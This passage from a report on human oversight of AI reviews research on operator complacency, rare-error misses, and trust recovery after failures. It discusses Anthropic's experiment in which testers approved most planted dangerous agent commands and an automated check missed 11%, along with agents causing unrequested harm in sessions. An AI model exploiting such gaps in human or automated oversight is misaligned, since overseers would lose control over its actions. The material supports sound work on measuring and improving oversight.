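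These runs were not error-free, since even the better version of the software missed two faults every 10 minutes. People whose software had constant reliability therefore faced at least a dozen failures an hour, and they still monitored it poorly. Those whose software always missed 7 of 16 faults had the most practice at catching them, yet did not do significantly better than those whose software missed 2, though the subgroups were too small for that comparison to be strong evidence. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted the main result from the idea that people form an opinion of a machine early and stop revising it if the machine keeps behaving the same way.

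In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman came closer to an error-free run by making the automation fail only once in a half-hour session. People with several tasks to do were more likely to miss the failure if it came late in the session than early.

Operators often handle the first failure after a good run worse than later ones, which researchers call the first-failure effect. It is difficult to study because each person has only one first failure, and afterwards they know the system can fail. At the end of the 1992 experiment, the software stopped working altogether for 20 minutes. People used to constant reliability then caught more faults than before, though still fewer than the other group. A catch rate averaged over many failures therefore tends to overstate how well operators handle the first one.

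### Missing things that are rare

A second line of research concerns the prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Wolfe and colleagues first examined it in visual search. When they cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, misses rose from 7% to 30%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists later studies that found the effect in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers, and notes that it has proved hard to reduce.

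The most realistic of these studies, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported recognising a planted case. They missed 15 of the 50 planted cancers (30%). Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers missed during normal screening.

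The six readers knew that the second reading was a study and that no patient depended on it, so rarity was not the only difference between the two readings. Evans and colleagues argue that readers should have been more motivated when the patients seemed real, which would work against their result.

It's less clear what changed in the radiologists' judgment. If they had only become more willing to pass a doubtful image, false alarms should have fallen sharply as misses rose, but they fell only from 27% to 20%. In the signal detection model described earlier, a threshold shift that produced this drop would raise misses from 12% to only about 17%. The remaining 13 points of the increase would have to come from worse discrimination, perhaps because of interruptions or less careful looking. However, the 20% comes from just 50 images. A pure threshold shift would imply a true false alarm rate of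 about 10%, which is near the lowest rate consistent with the data.

Across the literature, a shift in the threshold is the better-supported explanation. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to answer "absent" (a standardised effect of 1.80), but their discrimination did not change reliably. The 1.80 is probably too high, because smaller studies reported larger shifts, a common sign that weak results went unpublished. In most of the studies, targets appeared 2–5% of the time. Few studies went below 1%, where many AI systems now operate.

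The shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Jones and colleagues found that people need feedback to stop following an AI that is often wrong. But when the AI is nearly always right, feedback on every case could make operators more lenient. Telling them about the errors they missed seems safer than confirming each correct approval.

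Operators who get no feedback may become stricter in some tasks. Caruso and colleagues describe classification experiments in which people widened their idea of a category as clear examples of it became rare. A reviewer who no longer sees false citations might similarly start rejecting awkward sentences. The rejection rate would then stay up even though the reviewer was stopping nothing dangerous, which is another reason to record why operators reject an output.

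Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, offer a different explanation. They had 60 people search 1,420 displays each for a letter T among Ls, and after a quarter of the searches asked whether their mind had wandered. Most of their analyses attributed the bulk of the prevalence effect to mind wandering. People can't always report where their attention was, and an online letter search is duller than most jobs. If the finding holds for operators, though, breaks and varied work should help more than warnings about the consequences of a miss.

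Adding more reviewers doesn't necessarily help either. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) studied people who label images to train AI. In one experiment, where 10% of images contained the target, individuals missed more than half of the targets, and combining several people's judgments raised the miss rate. For example, if three reviewers each catch 40% of errors independently, and at least two must flag an error to stop an output, the team catches only 35%. If any one of them can stop an output, the team catches 78%, but any reviewer's false alarm also stops an output.

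### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on whether people notice a dangerous command among the many routine ones that a coding agent asks them to approve. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They knew they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, though nothing dangerous ever ran.

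Testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6%. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, an automated check that lets safe actions proceed and blocks risky ones. It blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. The rest of the table follows from those figures:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
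|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Using both auto mode and human review would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than auto mode alone. Testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they were weakest where a second check was most needed. Multiplying the two miss rates would be wrong because the checks did not fail independently. A person who saw only the actions that auto mode allowed would also be working under different conditions, with fewer prompts and rarer dangers.

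Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat, which suggests that the later commands weren't harder to recognise as dangerous.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. The drop resembles the decline that Parasuraman and colleagues found, but the testers who got through more than 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Suppose half the testers were careful and refused 29% of dangerous commands at any point in the session, while the other half were quick and refused 5%. The early rate would be 17%. If only the quick testers reached 50 prompts, the late rate would be 5%, even though nobody's checking had declined. Both explanations may well be partly true. Anthropic could separate them by choosing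 the position of the command at random before each session and counting the testers who never got that far.

The single command per person is a strength in another respect. It measures the first failure, before repeated planting has made the tester suspicious.

The 13.6% estimate has a margin of error of about two points for these testers, but it is less reliable for developers at work. The testers used a test environment instead of their own code, so they would have lost nothing if a database had been deleted. Knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful, but probably not as careful as they would have been with their own code.

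Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since the article announced that auto mode would replace manual approval as the default for several plans. The article doesn't report how many safe commands the testers and auto mode refused in the experiment, and a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. At Gusto, which uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions included a block, but that doesn't show how many of the blocks were right. On his blog the next day, the software developer Simon Willison accepted that people tire of confirming actions, but he pointed to the 11% that auto mode missed and asked for more independent confirmation of its resistance to attacks.

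Data from real use suggest the same thing. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had an AI model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and flagged sessions are not typical.

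### Approving commands but rejecting plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but Anthropic found that they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are not approving everything out of habit.

A user may reject a sound plan because they want something else, and a command that lists files gives them much less to disagree with, so the difference doesn't show that users catch errors in plans 13 times as often. Still, a plan arrives less often than a permission prompt, is written in plainer language and gives the user more chance to change the result. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains, so even a careful reading of the prompt wouldn't reveal the danger.

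The same paper analysed 290 user reports about agents and files, and judged that problems with the user's review had contributed in 105. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt had not contained enough information. Because the sample includes only reports of things going wrong, it can't show how often auto-approval is harmless. A low catch rate could reflect either unchecked actions or uninformative prompts, and more attention helps only when the prompt contains evidence of the danger.

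Many users go on to remove permission prompts. As of June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. An organisation that calculates approval rates only from the prompts users still see would miss this, because those rates exclude actions that run without a prompt.

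### Whether checking less is a mistake

Researchers disagree about whether people check less because their attention fails or because they are sensibly saving effort. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) takes the second view, arguing that a reviewer who skims is weighing the effort of checking against its benefits. If a missed defect seems unlikely to have consequences, a shallow review is rational, even for someone who means to be careful. Evans and colleagues similarly think that reluctance to report rare things is usually adaptive, though perhaps not in cancer screening.

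Let p be the chance that an output is wrong, h the chance that a check would catch the error, L the loss if the error gets through, and k the cost of the check. Checking pays when:

- p × h × L > k

Suppose a check takes 2 minutes and catches half of all errors, and each missed error takes 10 hours to repair. If 1% of outputs are wrong, a check saves 3 minutes on average and is worth doing. If the error rate falls to 0.25%, it saves 45 seconds and is not. The break-even point is one error in 150 outputs. At the lower error rate, checking would pay only for outputs where a missed error costs more than about 27 hours, so a sensible operator would keep checking those and stop checking the rest. (The optimal sampling rate discussed earlier applies the same reasoning to an agent that runs continuously.)

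The operator has to know the error rate p, though, and an error-free run is poor evidence of it. Someone who isn't checking will see very few errors however many there are. Even with thorough checking, it takes a long run to show that errors are rare. By the rule of three, 450 error-free outputs would put the error rate below one in 150 with 95% confidence if every check were perfect. If checks catch only half of all errors, it takes 900. An operator who starts checking less after 50 good outputs is therefore guessing that errors are rare.

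Saving effort on checks can also be rational for the operator and bad for everyone else. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua) models a recruiter who gets an AI's opinion of a candidate and can either follow it or make an effort to find out the right answer for certain. The recruiter gains 1 for a correct decision and loses C by making the effort, so the effort is worthwhile only if the AI leaves them less than 1 − C sure. Suppose C is 0.1. If the AI leaves the recruiter 80% sure, they make the effort, are always right, and end up with 0.9. If a better AI leaves them 95% sure, they follow it and average 0.95, but 5% of their decisions are now wrong, which is worse for the employer.

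Dell'Acqua ran an experiment with 181 professional recruiters, who each assessed 44 CVs for a software job. He randomly assigned each recruiter a perfect AI, a good one, a weaker one or none, and told them which they had. Recruiters with higher-quality AI judged applicants less accurately than those with lower-quality AI, spent less time on each CV and were more likely to select the candidate the AI recommended. These effects came mainly from the more experienced recruiters.

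He concludes that an employer may sometimes do better with a weaker AI. This would be a strange remedy for a safety-critical system, because it adds real errors in the hope that people will catch them. Planted errors can raise attention without adding real ones.

The effort of checking also depends on how many other checks the operator has to do. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that refers 5 of an agent's actions a day to a person with one that refers 500. The second guard's routine referrals use up attention that the person needs for dangerous actions, though most people think this guard is safer. For example, suppose the first guard refers only 60% of dangerous actions and the person stops 90% of those. Together they stop 54% of dangerous actions. If the second guard refers every dangerous action, but the person is so tired of prompts that they stop only 15%, far more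 dangerous actions get through.

The older laboratory evidence doesn't settle the dispute. According to *A SAMPLING MODEL TO ASCERTAIN AUTOMATION-INDUCED COMPLACENCY IN MULTI-TASK ENVIRONMENTS*, the best way to divide attention in that flight simulation didn't depend on how reliable the automation was. The automation's reliability therefore didn't justify the inefficient checking described earlier. But that checking improved over time, which doesn't fit growing complacency.

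Looking at which checks disappear makes it easier to tell the two explanations apart. An operator who is sensibly saving effort will drop the checks on trivial outputs and keep those on dangerous ones, while one whose attention has wandered will neglect both. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands, which looks more like inattention, although they had little to lose by approving them. The rejected plans suggest that users still spend effort where they expect it to matter. An organisation can test its own operators by comparing how far catch rates have fallen for high-severity and low-severity errors.

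### What gets past both the system and the operator

Even if operators check less than they should, the work may be getting safer. Let p again be the system's error rate, and let d be the operator's catch rate over all its errors, including those in outputs they never checked. Then:

- residual failure rate = p(1 − d)

Suppose a system improves over a year while its operator checks less and less, and then an update undoes the improvement:

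| | Error rate (p) | Catch rate (d) | Errors stopped by the operator, per 1,000 outputs | Errors that get through, per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of year | 1% | 50% | 5 | 5 |
| End of year | 0.25% | 10% | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| After the update | 1% | 10% | 1 | 9 |

By the end of the year, the operator catches only one error in ten, but fewer than half as many errors get through as before, so the people who depend on the work are safer. The operator's checking contributes almost nothing to this, because 2.25 errors get through with it and 2.5 would get through without it.

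In the last row, the system is no worse than it was at the start, but nearly twice as many errors get through because operators are checking less, which the organisation may not realise. The residual failure rate fell all year, so anyone looking only at that figure would have had no reason to worry. The organisation should report p and d separately, and also report how many errors would get through if p returned to its worst level of the past year.

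The better an operator's checks were, the more an organisation can lose when they decline. If an operator who catches 50% of errors stops checking altogether, the rate of uncaught errors doubles, and halving the system's error rate would make up for that. An operator who catches 95% lets only one error in 20 through, so if they stop checking, the system's error rate would have to fall 20-fold to compensate.

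The formula also counts every error equally, so for high-stakes work p and d should cover only severe errors. Severe errors are so rare that d will usually have to be estimated from planted ones.

### Measuring the effect of a long run

All the declines described here took place within hours. It is not yet known whether checking keeps falling over months of error-free work, levels off or recovers overnight. An organisation with enough operators can investigate this in its own data.

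A standard programme of planted errors won't show this decline, because each planted error ends the run. At one per 100 outputs, an operator will rarely go more than a few hundred outputs without meeting an error. The organisation can instead vary the gap at random, so that each operator sometimes gets a planted error after about 50 clean outputs and sometimes after about 1,000. Comparing the same people at both lengths avoids the problem with Anthropic's early and late testers. Roughly 80 planted errors at each length would give a good chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60%. A team of 50 could reach that number if each person got two planted errors at each length.

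A run should start from the last error the operator noticed, whether planted or real. Audits can then show whether the run was error-free or the operator missed errors. Logging breaks and days off can also help explain a decline in checking. If the catch rate falls during a shift and recovers by the next morning, tiredness or boredom is the likely cause, and shorter shifts may fix it. A decline that persists after a weekend off is more likely to reflect what the operator has come to believe about the system.

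## How trust recovers after a failure

Operators usually trust a system less after they notice it fail, then regain trust if it keeps working. How far their trust should recover depends on how reliable the system is now, which may differ from how reliable it was before the failure or how reliable they had thought it was.

### Depth, speed and final level

An organisation can describe a recovery using the operator's forecasts and its own audits. Let E₀ be the operator's forecast of correct outputs per 100 just before the failure, E₁ the lowest forecast after it, and E₂ the forecast once it has stopped changing. Let R be the audited number of correct outputs per 100 after any repair. Then:

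- depth of the drop = E₀ − E₁
- time to half recovery = the number of cases until the forecast has regained half of the drop
- final gap = E₂ − R

Suppose an AI that summarises contracts leaves out a termination clause. Three operators who had expected 96% of its summaries to be correct now expect 76%. The developer changes the system, and audits find that 90% of the new version's summaries are correct.

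| | Final forecast | Time to half recovery | Share of the drop regained | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator F | 96 | 40 cases | 100% | +6 |
| Operator G | 90 | 120 cases | 70% | 0 |
| Operator H | 80 | Not reached | 20% | −10 |

Operator F's trust has fully recovered, but F expects 4 errors per 100 when the system makes 10. Operator G regained only 70% of the trust lost after the failure and is the only operator whose forecast is right. If the operators' original forecast of 96 correct per 100 was too high even before the failure, then the failure corrected their overtrust, and a full recovery would undo that correction.

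To measure how far trust falls after a failure, the organisation needs operators' forecasts from before it, so it has to collect them routinely. It should ask operators for new forecasts within a day of the failure, then at the same intervals as after an update. It can compare these with forecasts from operators who didn't see the failure, which may be changing for other reasons.

### Faults in a simulated pasteurisation plant

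The idea of a recovery curve goes back to an experiment published by John Lee and Neville Moray in 1992 and described in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant for 60 trials over three days, and could set each of its two pumps and its heater to automatic or manual control. A pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40. Participants rated their trust after every trial. Their trust rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault.

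Lee and Moray modelled trust on each trial as depending on trust in the previous trial, the plant's output and whether a fault had occurred. In a simple model of this kind, which works like the learning rule described earlier, a fixed share φ of the lost trust carries over from one trial to the next, so the time to half recovery is:

- n = ln(0.5) / ln(φ)

If 80% of the loss in trust carries over from each trial to the next, trust regains half of that loss in about 3 trials. In the simple model, trust eventually returns to its old level if the system's reliability does, so the model would fit Operator H badly. An analyst should estimate the final level of trust from the data instead of assuming it.

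### A car that swerved twice

*How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) tracked drivers' trust during and after a failure. Forty people used a driving simulator with conditional automation, which lets drivers do other things, such as watching videos, but requires them to take over when necessary. Each person completed three motorway drives of about 15 minutes. In the third, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds, either early or late in the drive. Drivers rated their trust from 1 to 7 eight times per drive, and eye-tracking glasses recorded how much they watched the road.

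Trust fell immediately, by an average of 31% after an early failure and 35% after a late one. It began to rise within 10 seconds of the end of the second swerve and recovered fully over the rest of the drive. The researchers analysed recovery only for the 20 drivers with early failures; the others had about three minutes of driving left.

Drivers watched the road more when the failure began and less again as soon as it ended. Their monitoring returned to normal faster than their trust, much as the programmers' scrutiny in the earlier experiment seemed to fade after one correct task. Ebinger and colleagues couldn't tell whether trust and behaviour really differed in this way. If they do, an operator could still report reduced trust after going back to checking as little as before. Organisations should measure how long both the distrust and the extra checking last.

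The drivers probably didn't have good grounds for trusting the car as much as before. Nobody had repaired it or told them why it swerved. After the second early failure, it drove about 24 km without a fault. A car that still swerved at random, twice every 33 km on average, would drive that far without swerving about one time in four. The drivers turned out to be right, but only because the researchers had programmed no more failures.

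The participants may also have partly expected the swerves. In the previous drive, they had faced heavy rain, slight swerves and a threat of losing half their payment, and their trust had averaged 3.8, compared with 5.7 in the first drive. However, the researchers had told them that each drive used a different version of the system.

The percentages depend on how the scale is numbered. A fall from 6 to 4 on a scale from 1 to 7 is 33%, but the same answers on a scale from 0 to 6 would be a fall from 5 to 3, which is 40%. A drop in a forecast doesn't depend on how a scale is numbered.

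### Why early and late failures seemed to differ

Earlier studies disagreed about whether early or late failures damage trust more. Ebinger and colleagues argue that the results differed because researchers measured trust at different times. One study used a questionnaire after the session and found that late failures were worse. Another added up changes in trust during the session and found that early failures were worse.

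Both results can occur even if every failure has the same effect. Suppose a session has ten periods, and an operator who normally expects 90 correct outputs in 100 drops to 60 after a failure, then regains 5 points per period:

| | Failure in period 2 | Failure in period 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of the drop | 30 | 30 |
| Forecast at the end of the session | 90 | 65 |
| Average forecast over the session | 79.5 | 84.5 |

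The final forecast makes the late failure look worse because the operator has had little time to recover. The average makes the early failure look worse because it includes the whole recovery from that failure but only the start of the recovery from the late one. Comparing ratings just before and just after each failure avoids both problems. Ebinger and colleagues made this comparison and found no significant difference between early and late failures.

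With 20 drivers in each group, the experiment could have missed a fairly large difference between the drops after early and late failures. The late drop could plausibly have been anywhere from 12 percentage points smaller than the early drop to 19 points larger. The late failure came about ten minutes into a drive, so the experiment can't show how an operator would react to a first failure after six months without one.

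### Why failures move trust more than successes

In the memory experiment described earlier, *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* reports how much people's trust changed after each answer from the aid, on a scale from 0 to 100. These are the average changes when people's own answers were the same and only the aid's correctness differed:

| | Aid right | Aid wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person wrong before and after the advice | +1.6 | −4.2 |
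| Person right before and after the advice | +1.2 | −3.7 |

A failure moved trust about three times as much as a success. Researchers call this negativity bias, but it isn't necessarily a mistake. Under the simple learning rule described earlier, each outcome moves the estimate by a fixed share of the gap between what the person expected and what happened. For someone who expects the aid to be right 80% of the time, that gap is 20 points after a success and 80 after a failure, so a failure should count four times as much. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group, so a ratio of three may be slightly low. After 40 trials, average trust in the three groups was 57, 74 and 82, which at least matches the order of the aid's reliability.

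The more reliable a system is, the more an operator's trust should fall after a failure relative to how much it rises after a success. If a system is right 99% of the time, one failure should lower the operator's estimate of its reliability 99 times as much as one success raises it. A sharp drop in trust after a rare error is therefore weak evidence that the operator has overreacted.

A correct answer from the aid raised trust by 1.9 points when it saved people from a wrong answer, but by only 1.2 points when they had already been right. This difference makes sense if people were judging how useful the aid is, but not if they were judging how often it is right.

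Professionals show the same asymmetry. In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust*, 50 licensed US pharmacists checked whether pills matched a prescription. They were shown the AI's prediction before deciding in one block of 100 cases, and in another were shown it only if it contradicted their decision. After each case, they learned whether they and the AI had been right, then rated their trust from 0 to 100. Their ratings changed by an average of 3.0 points after a correct prediction and 15.8 after a wrong one.

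Trust fell most, by about 18 points, when the AI challenged a pharmacist who had rightly accepted the pills. It fell by about 11 points when the AI silently agreed with a pharmacist who had wrongly rejected them, although there were fewer than 30 such cases. It fell by about 10 to 13 points when the AI approved the wrong drug, even though that error could harm a patient and a false challenge mostly wastes time. The size of a drop may therefore reflect how annoying or obvious an error was more than how dangerous it was, so organisations should record the severity of each failure separately.

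Each further error reduced trust by about 0.4 points less than the one before, so the twentieth would cause a drop about 8 points smaller than the first. This could mean that pharmacists had learned what to expect or had got used to errors. The study measured only ratings, so it can't show whether they also stopped checking.

The pharmacists may have recovered faster than these averages suggest, because the researchers excluded changes in trust more than three standard deviations from the mean. In the block where the AI gave its opinion first, the remaining changes add up to a fall of about 70 points per person, which is hard to believe on a 100-point scale. Many of the excluded changes were therefore probably large rises, such as when a pharmacist moved the slider back up after the next correct answer.

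The researchers also selected cases that lowered the AI's accuracy from 98.5% to 79%, so it made about one error in five cases instead of one in 67. At its normal accuracy, each error would be more of a surprise, and the pharmacists would see far more correct cases in which to regain trust.

### Differences between operators

Averages can also hide different reactions. Research on how trust changes distinguishes three types of people. Bayesian decision-makers adjust their trust as evidence accumulates, and it gradually settles. Oscillators' trust swings widely after successes and failures, and disbelievers' trust stays low. In an experiment with an automated threat detector, disbelievers were the least likely to follow its recommendations blindly.

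If five operators recover the next day and five never recover, the team's average will show a half recovery that none of them had. The organisation should therefore calculate the depth, speed and final gap for each operator before averaging them. The researchers could predict a person's type from personal characteristics with 70% accuracy. That may be little better than always guessing the most common type, depending on how common it is, so an operator's own past forecasts are a safer guide. The types also describe people in only one task, and someone who disbelieves a poor system may trust a good one.

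### When trust doesn't follow an improvement

If a system starts out with low reliability, trust in it may not recover even after it becomes perfect. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, 2024), people judged 300 times whether an image was mostly blue or mostly orange, with advice from an automated aid. For one group, the aid's reliability rose in steps from 50% to 100%, but the group's trust declined. In a second experiment, the aid's reliability started at 70% and reached 100% halfway through. Trust rose until the halfway point, then levelled off.

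Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that trust is hard to regain once people have used an unreliable system, and that people should start using a system only when it is reliable enough. The first group's aid was initially right half the time on a two-choice question, which is no better than guessing, so they had good reason to distrust it at first. But their accuracy rose as the aid improved, so they were apparently still using its advice while reporting less trust in it.

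A lack of visible evidence doesn't easily explain why trust rose only in the other group. Nobody told participants whether the aid was right, so the group that started at 50% may not have noticed the improvement. But their main evidence was how often the aid agreed with their own judgment, and that agreement should have risen more for this group because their aid improved more.

The comparison between the two groups has other weaknesses. The researchers recruited the 70% group later instead of assigning people to the groups at random. This group also reported lower trust in the first block than the group with the 50% aid, so its trust had more room to rise. A bad start could plausibly do lasting damage, but this experiment doesn't prove it. Feedback may not be enough to make trust match an aid's reliability. In the experiment by Holland and Neyedli described earlier, people's accuracy rose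 and fell with the aid's, but their trust didn't.

Seventy per cent was enough in a colour-judging task, but would be far too low for most high-stakes work. Operators who supervised a poor early version may also underrate its replacement. An organisation can measure this by comparing their forecasts of the new version's accuracy with those of similar operators who have used only that version. If experienced operators expect 82 correct outputs in 100, newcomers expect 91 and audits find 92, the old version is probably still lowering the experienced operators' trust.

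### Warranted recovery and forgetting

Recovery is warranted when an operator has evidence that the system is reliable again, such as an audit, a tested repair or enough outputs that they checked and found correct. But trust can also recover because the failure has faded from memory, and the operator's forecast rises in both cases.

One way to tell them apart is to work out how much evidence the recovery needed. Suppose a fault made 2% of outputs wrong, and the developer's repair has an even chance of having removed it completely. After n correct outputs in a row, the chance that the repair worked is:

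- 1 / (1 + 0.98ⁿ)

Suppose a fault affected 2% of an AI's outputs, and the operator initially thinks a repair is as likely to have failed as to have worked. If the operator then sees no faults, the probability that the repair worked is 60% after 20 outputs and 73% after 50. Reaching 95% takes about 146 outputs, or about 293 if the operator would notice the fault only half the time. An operator who is fully confident after 20 outputs has regained trust faster than the evidence justifies, unless they know something else about the repair.

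An operator who returns from three weeks' leave has seen no new outputs. If their forecast has risen anyway, and nobody has told them about a repair, they have probably begun to forget the failure. The organisation can also compare faults that developers repaired with similar faults that they didn't. If trust recovers equally fast after both, the repairs didn't restore it.

When a fault has not been fixed, planted errors of the same kind can show whether operators still watch for it. Operators may reasonably regain trust in the system as a whole, since most of its outputs are still good, but they should stay alert to the kind of output that went wrong. If they caught 50% of such errors before the failure, 85% just after it, and 50% again three months later, they are no better at catching the error than they were before the failure.

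### False alerts in air traffic control

Air traffic controllers can work for years with a conflict alert that is often wrong. The alert warns them that two aircraft may soon come too close. If each false alert permanently reduced their trust, they might begin to ignore true ones. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect.

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, looked for this effect in radar records of 497 alerts from five facilities and classified 47% of the alerts as false. At facilities with more false alerts, controllers were no more likely to ignore true alerts or respond late to them, and aircraft were no more likely to come too close to each other. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded.

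This doesn't show that controllers trusted the alert. They were watching the traffic themselves, so they could often see a conflict coming and judge whether an alert was right. Even controllers who didn't trust the alert very much had good reason to respond to one that is right about half the time, because a missed conflict could kill hundreds of people. Five facilities are also too few to rule out a modest cry-wolf effect, and they may have differed in traffic or staffing as well as in false alerts.

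The laboratory experiment in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* had a different result. Student pilots performed a task like flying an aircraft while an alert system helped them watch for other traffic. As the system produced more false alerts, the pilots complied with it less and did better at the flying task. They may have been saving attention for the flying task, which the alerts interrupted. Experience could also explain the difference, since students have less practice judging traffic than working controllers do.

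A false alert rate also depends on how a study defines a false alert. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, used the duration of alerts and controllers' responses to estimate that 62% of en-route conflict alerts and 91% of warnings that an aircraft was too low were nuisances. Using these estimates to test whether nuisance alerts make controllers respond less would be circular, because the estimates depend partly on whether controllers responded. Wickens and colleagues avoided this by classifying alerts as true or false independently of controllers' responses.

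*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 short-term conflict alerts from a system in West African airspace over 11 months, and experts judged 313 of them false. The reassuring result from a system where 47% of alerts were false shouldn't be applied to a system with so many. Two true alerts in 11 months are far too few to measure whether controllers still respond to them, so an organisation with an alarm like this would have to test its operators with simulated conflicts.

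### Apologies, explanations and demonstrated repairs

After a failure, a developer may apologise, explain what went wrong, or show that the system now handles the cases it got wrong. An apology alone is almost no evidence about future reliability, since a chatbot can apologise for an error and repeat it in its next answer. In experiments with robots and other machines, apologies have sometimes but not always restored trust. When they do, the extra trust is unwarranted unless the developer has also fixed the system.

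An explanation of a failure can be evidence, because it may show which outputs the fault affected. For example, Anthropic's explanation of the Claude Code faults let customers distrust that product for the affected period without distrusting its underlying models.

Explanations may also reduce the drop in trust if people hear them before the failure. In one of the driving-simulator experiments mentioned earlier, researchers told some drivers in advance that glare from large white surfaces could confuse the car's sensors and trigger an emergency stop, and let them experience one during practice. After a later malfunction, these drivers' trust fell by 0.08 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.47 for unprepared drivers. But the groups had only 12 and 11 people, and the researchers tested for a drop in each group separately, not for a difference between them. The preparation also included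 practice, so the explanation may not have been what helped.

Even if the effect is real, it isn't clear that it improved calibration. Drivers who learn that a car can malfunction should arguably trust it a little less from then on and have less reason to be surprised later, but these drivers' trust before the drive wasn't significantly lower. The preparation may have protected their trust from a failure without making it more accurate.

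A demonstrated repair is stronger evidence. In the earlier example, an operator who gave the repair an even chance of having worked needed about 146 correct outputs to be 95% sure of it. If a convincing demonstration raises that initial chance to 80%, the operator needs only about 77. The demonstration justifies a faster recovery of trust, but not an immediate one.

Demonstrations can easily make operators trust a repair more than the evidence justifies. If a developer reruns ten random examples of a task the AI used to fail and all ten succeed, the true failure rate on that task could still be as high as 26%. The evidence is even weaker if the developer used those ten examples to design the repair. The change may also have broken something else, as updates often do. A better demonstration would use new cases of the kind that failed, along with a random sample of previously audited cases,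 and would show operators the failures as well as the successes.

An organisation can test whether such messages restore too much trust by randomly choosing which one each operator receives. Suppose audits find that a repaired system is right 90% of the time, and operators give these forecasts a month later:

| Message after the repair | Average forecast | Final gap |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of the update only | 84 | −6 |
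| Notice and explanation | 90 | 0 |
| Notice, explanation and apology | 95 | +5 |

The apology restored the most trust, but it left operators expecting half as many errors as the system makes. A developer that chose the message that restored the most trust would therefore leave operators trusting the system too much.

If individual forecasts have a standard deviation of about 10 points, detecting a 5-point difference takes roughly 60 operators per message. Smaller organisations would have to combine results from several incidents. Organisations should also compare how many planted errors each group catches, since a message that leaves forecasts accurate could still make operators check less. They should warn every operator about any remaining fault and vary only the apology, the detail of the explanation or the form of the demonstration.

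## What current rules and proposals require of human oversight

Most organisations can choose whether to measure how well their operators catch an AI's errors. Laws and official guidance increasingly require human oversight, but they mostly cover the overseer's training, information and powers, and few require evidence that the overseer stops errors. Regulators in two older fields ask for more. Nuclear regulators expect the crew and control room to be tested together before a plant operates, and rules for assisted driving require the car to check continuously whether the driver is paying attention.

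### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility for high-risk AI between providers, which put a system on the market, and deployers, which use it. High-risk AI includes systems used in hiring, credit scoring, and products such as medical devices.

Article 14 covers the system's design. AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025), a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, reproduces the article in full. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must make sure people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on it, a tendency the Act calls automation bias.

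Article 14 of the Act requires awareness of automation bias but not its prevention, though VDE, a German engineering association, lists prevention among the Act's requirements. Awareness is a low bar, because an operator who has learned about automation bias can still accept most of a system's wrong outputs. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it remains hard to define when oversight is "effective" or when overseers recognise automation bias. For most of the uses on the Act's high-risk list, the provider assesses its own compliance.

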